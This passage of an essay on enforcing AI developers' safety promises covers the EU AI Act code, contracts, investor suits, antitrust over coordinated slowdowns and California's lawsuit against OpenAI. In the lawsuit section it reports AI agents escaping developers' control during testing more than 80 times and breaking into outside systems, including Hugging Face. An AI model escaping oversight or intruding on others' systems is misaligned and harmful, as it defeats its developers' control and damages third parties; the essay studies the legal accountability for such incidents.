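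The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that accompanies a compulsory law. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

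Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under the AI Act, whether or not it signs the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties until European standards are ready, while other companies must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. So companies sign mostly for convenience and a better relationship with their regulator.

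Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Reports that more than 180 organisations have signed an EU code refer to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

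The Act requires the Commission and a board of national representatives to check regularly whether signatories are achieving the code's aims. The Commission's AI Office is supposed to encourage revisions as technical standards appear. Departing from the code does not by itself break the law. The Commission would have to show that the signatory had failed in one of its duties under the Act. But the code makes this easier to show, because it describes in detail what a company meeting those duties would normally do.

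The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's sale, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

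The first formal step came on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. A developer risks a fine for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient.

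The AI Office still needs to find out about problems before it can act on them. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

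### Contracts, investors and insurers

A customer can also enforce a promise without a regulator by writing the developer's safety framework into a contract, as Australia advised businesses to do with its guardrails. If the developer breaks the promise, the customer must show that it was part of the contract and, to recover damages, usually that the breach caused a loss.

New disclosure laws could help small buyers, which can rarely change a supplier's terms. National Law Review expects the Illinois act to change supplier contracts and the checks buyers make before purchasing, because buyers will be able to ask for audit summaries and transparency reports. A buyer can refuse to deal with a developer that has no audit without having to prove a breach.

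OpenAI has already made a binding promise of this general kind to a public official. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was among the officials who had to clear the company's restructuring in 2025. As part of that process, OpenAI signed an agreement that requires, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico. Bonta could get a firm commitment because OpenAI needed his approval, whereas the companies invited to the Munich and Seoul meetings needed no approval from the hosts.

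Investors in the United States can sue a company over a false statement, but they generally have to show that the statement was material, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that it caused them to lose money. These lawsuits will matter more as privately held developers sell shares to the public, because a fall in the share price is easy to measure.

Courts are wary of treating a code as a statement of fact, however. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, arguing that the code had misled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because it considered the code "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably respond the same way to an AI company's statement that it aims to develop models responsibly, but a statement that it had completed a particular test would be easier to sue over.

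Trout proposes an insurer for catastrophic AI risks that would inspect developers. It could sanction them by raising premiums for those with weak precautions, or by refusing to pay if a developer had lied in its application.

### The claims that followed the break-ins

An organisation whose systems an AI agent entered could sue for the damage without mentioning any promise the developer had made, but the developer's safety framework could be useful evidence of what the company thought a careful developer should do. American courts usually treat an industry's customary precautions as relevant to negligence but not decisive, and California's new law treats audits in much the same way.

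State officials acted on the break-ins first. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit makes two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. That claim depends partly on OpenAI's own assurances. Bonta's office says the company told the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG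 Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Those assurances were voluntary, but the state argues that making them was illegal because they were untrue.

The other claim, public nuisance, doesn't require a broken promise. California argues that unsafe testing endangered a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable even if it never signed a code.

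California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI reported to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people misled. If the court in this case used that method and found that OpenAI had misled a million customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a court order changing how the company works.

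OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with "publicly available information". If that is true, even an attorney general with subpoena power had trouble getting internal information from the company, though he can ask a judge to order disclosure in the lawsuit.

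### Antitrust and agreements to slow down

Antitrust law can work against a safety code that competitors write together. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate to slow development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

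The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding the pace of development together. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation. On their theory, Anthropic's six-week training delay in November was lawful if the company chose it alone, but an agreement by all four companies to wait six weeks would be unlawful.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise one another's proposals in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the US Supreme Court has held that competitors acting alike is not enough by itself to prove a conspiracy. If there was an agreement, the companies' safety argument might help them less than one would expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that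 price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. The plaintiffs reason in almost the same way, arguing that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Courts are generally more tolerant of joint technical standards, which can help customers as well as producers. Companies that agree on how to test a model for hacking ability therefore face less legal risk than companies that agree on when to release one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could probably publish tests without much legal risk, but a rule that members must stop training at a certain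 score would be much riskier.

This is a serious problem for voluntary codes, because a joint pause would remove the main reason companies give for not pausing alone. In the essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver would need careful limits, since companies could also use a safety agreement to protect their prices or keep out new competitors.

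### Why companies may promise less

Once promises become enforceable, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer of them. Suppose that a promise earns the company goodwill worth G. There is a chance q that the company will fail to keep it, even if it tries, and a chance p that outsiders will find out. If they do, the company loses reputation worth R and pays a fine F. It gains from making the promise only if

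G > qp(R + F).

For example, suppose G = 2, p = 0.4 and R = 10. An ambitious promise with a 25 percent chance of failure has an expected cost of 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 1 without a fine. This is less than G, so the company makes the promise. A fine of 20 raises the expected cost to 3, so the company no longer makes it. A modest promise with a 5 percent chance of failure has an expected cost of 0.6 even with the fine, so the company still makes that one.

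There is some weak evidence of this in practice. OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on wording that it admitted was ambiguous, so unclear drafting helped it. Eight weeks after California's act took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it gave other reasons and supported the stricter Illinois act later that year. Comparing all the companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 would be a better test.

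In August, after its own security incidents, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to the state's act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also endorsed the Illinois act (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). This is consistent with companies' competitive incentives, because a rule that binds every large developer doesn't put the most ambitious one at a disadvantage.

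Legislators can limit how vague companies make their promises by writing more of the text themselves. California lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the content to the company. The EU code goes further, because its drafters decided what signatories should do, and a company that dislikes the result can only decline to sign.

Another approach is to treat honest failures more leniently. California's act exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but it has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its own framework. When Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it risked only embarrassment. If a framework covered by the act set the same deadline today, that admission could expose the company to a penalty. The amount would depend on how serious the lapse was, but the safest legal course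 would be to leave the deadline out of the framework.
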